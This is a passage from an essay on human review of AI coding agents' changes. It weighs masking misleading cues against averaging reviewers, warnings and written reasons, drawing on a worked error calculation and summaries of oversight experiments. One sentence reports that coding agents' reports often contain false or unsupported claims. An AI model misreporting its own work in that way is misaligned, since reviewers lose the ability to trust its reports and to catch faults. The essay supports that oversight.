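Mean squared error is the average squared distance between the estimates and the true figure, so lower is better. Suppose the 40-hour line raises estimates by 10 hours on average, and estimates vary with a standard deviation of 12 hours.

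| Reviewers | Calculation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One who sees the claim | 100 + 144 | 244 |
| Average of three who see it | 100 + 48 | 148 |
| One for whom masking has removed the bias | 0 + 144 | 144 |
| Average of three masked reviewers | 0 + 48 | 48 |

One masked reviewer does slightly better than three who have all read the line. Adding a fourth unmasked reviewer would lower that group's figure to 136, but no number of extra reviewers could bring it below 100.

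The formula can also account for useful information lost to masking, which may make estimates more scattered. If masking removed all the bias, a masked reviewer would do better than an unmasked one only if the scatter stayed below about 15.6 hours, the square root of 244. If masking removed half the bias and left the scatter at 12 hours, the error would be 25 + 144 = 169, still well below 244.

Taking a majority vote similarly does little to correct verdicts when every reviewer has seen the claim. In the invented results for the paired-version test, reviewers approved 45% of faulty changes with the claim and 30% without it. Three reviewers who saw the claim and voted by majority would still approve about 43%. If any one of them could block a change, they would approve only 9% of faulty changes, but approvals of sound changes would fall from 90% to 73%. These figures assume that the reviewers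 are equally skilled and don't confer, and that all faults are equally hard to find.

### How the checking task affects the result

The form a reviewer fills in can matter, as can the information on the page. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had in fact written the figures. They randomly varied whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, whether workers who flagged an error had to enter the correct figure, and whether the most accurate 10% of workers would get a bonus.

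Neither the early suggestions nor the bonus made a meaningful difference. The result for early suggestions agrees with the medical experiment in which a run of good suggestions didn't make doctors more likely to accept the next one. People flagged fewer suggestions when they had to enter a correction, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. Raw accuracy was slightly higher with this requirement (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared in the full analysis.

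Beck and colleagues suggest having different people flag errors and correct them, so that flagging an error doesn't create more work for the person who flags it. This is a reason not to require code reviewers who reject a change to supply the fix. An engineer who suspects late on a Friday that a change will charge customers twice should be able to say so and leave the fix to someone else.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. Participants who were sceptical of AI and automation were more accurate, mainly because they missed fewer errors. However, distrust helped more than it usually would, because four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the results were wrong. Sceptics also rejected more correct suggestions, which would do more harm with an AI that was nearly always right. These results are therefore not a reason to hire only sceptics.

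The kind of error mattered much more than any of the experimental changes. People caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures, but only 31% of errors they couldn't recognise without understanding the rules for counting emissions. Just 21% accepted one correct suggestion that took specialist knowledge to justify. The researchers don't expect experts to behave exactly as their crowdworkers did, and these figures show where subject knowledge would probably have helped.

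*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports findings that seem to favour showing people more information. Untrained participants classified statements as true or false, sometimes with an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. If a well-calibrated AI puts that probability at 95%, anyone who follows it will be right 95% of the time. Participants did worse than that when the AI was confident, because they gave its estimate too little weight, mainly out of overconfidence in their own judgement, not distrust of the AI. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this did little harm.

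The best policy in that experiment let the AI decide alone when it was confident and gave people the uncertain cases along with its estimate, though showing the estimate in those cases added almost nothing. But when people had to make every decision, they did significantly better with the AI's estimates than without them. The experiment used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The researchers calculate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model from 2026, the best policy would still give people some cases but would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI.

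This doesn't undermine the case for masking, because the estimates were calibrated and therefore diagnostic. An agent that reports "no customer can be charged twice" gives no such probability, and Yang and colleagues found that coding agents' reports often contain false or unsupported claims. If a team had a separate checking model with a good record on similar changes, permanently hiding its estimate would waste information. The engineer should see the estimate after recording a first verdict, and the team could then check the log to see whether the engineer tends to give it too little weight. The overconfidence in the experiment suggests that many engineers would.

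Neither experiment tested domain experts, and Oberlader and Verschuere mostly tested people new to risk assessment. Spadini and colleagues tested developers but didn't compare experts with novices. The evidence for choosing a format therefore comes largely from non-experts.

### Warnings, accountability and reasons

Telling reviewers to ignore the irrelevant parts of a page may not work, though it is easier than changing the page. Oberlader and Verschuere cite a meta-analysis of 8,474 participants in which evidence still influenced jurors' verdicts after they were told to disregard it. Warnings also failed in the anchoring replications, though the workshop for software developers did better.

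Holding people accountable for their judgments has had mixed results. It increased dilution among undergraduates and had no effect on it in two of the audit experiments. Reviewers who expect to defend a verdict have a reason to work harder, but that expectation doesn't show them which details to ignore. Paying a bonus was no more effective in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, although the bonus was small.

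Asking reviewers for written reasons doesn't necessarily bring them back to the evidence. In Oberlader and Verschuere's experiment, participants included irrelevant facts in the reasons they gave. Of the 140 who had read these facts and put the risk above the score, 109 justified it with details of the case, such as the offender's lack of empathy. They evidently saw nothing wrong with using them. A requirement to cite evidence also did little to help the AI judges in Brown and colleagues' study.

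Written reasons mostly help the next person who reads them. If an engineer writes "approved, given the amount of work involved" in a log, a colleague can immediately see that an irrelevant cue affected the decision. But written reasons won't reveal an influence the engineer never noticed. Asking for estimates as frequencies is also easy to add and may improve the estimates, but neither practice is a substitute for removing the cue.

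### What masking costs

Somebody has to prepare the masked version. If that takes 10 minutes per change, a team with 20 changes a week spends an extra 3 hours and 20 minutes, or about 8% on top of the 40 hours that careful reviews would take. Software could hide fixed fields, such as the sponsor's name and the hours, in almost no time. Free text takes longer because an agent might mention the sponsor or an earlier approval anywhere in its messages. Staged release also interrupts the reviewer, who may have to wait for the next batch of material and then work out where they left off.

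Lost context is a bigger risk when the coordinator doesn't understand the work. Someone who knows nothing about payments could remove "the bank rejects reused keys after 24 hours" as background detail, and the reviewer would approve a retry that fails on the second day. The coordinator needs some subject knowledge too, and reviewers need a way to ask for facts they think are missing. The team could log those requests to learn which items it should stop hiding.

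Some cues also remain after masking. Rahman and colleagues note in their survey paper that reviewers infer whether an AI wrote a change from its description, tests and commits (saved sets of code changes). An experienced engineer may recognise an agent's habit of writing long comments, and in a team of five, everyone knows who works on payments. Even a wrong guess about the author can influence a reviewer. To find out how often reviewers can identify the author, the team can ask them to name the author after they record a verdict, then compare their success rate with chance.

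Masking is therefore easiest to justify when a cue is simple to remove and irrelevant to the question. The claim about hours meets both conditions when the question is whether the code is correct. Hiding an author's identity takes more effort and may not work. Reviewers would lose too much if the agent's summary were hidden permanently, since it sometimes explains things that aren't clear from the code alone. Holding it back until the engineer has recorded a verdict adds only a few minutes.
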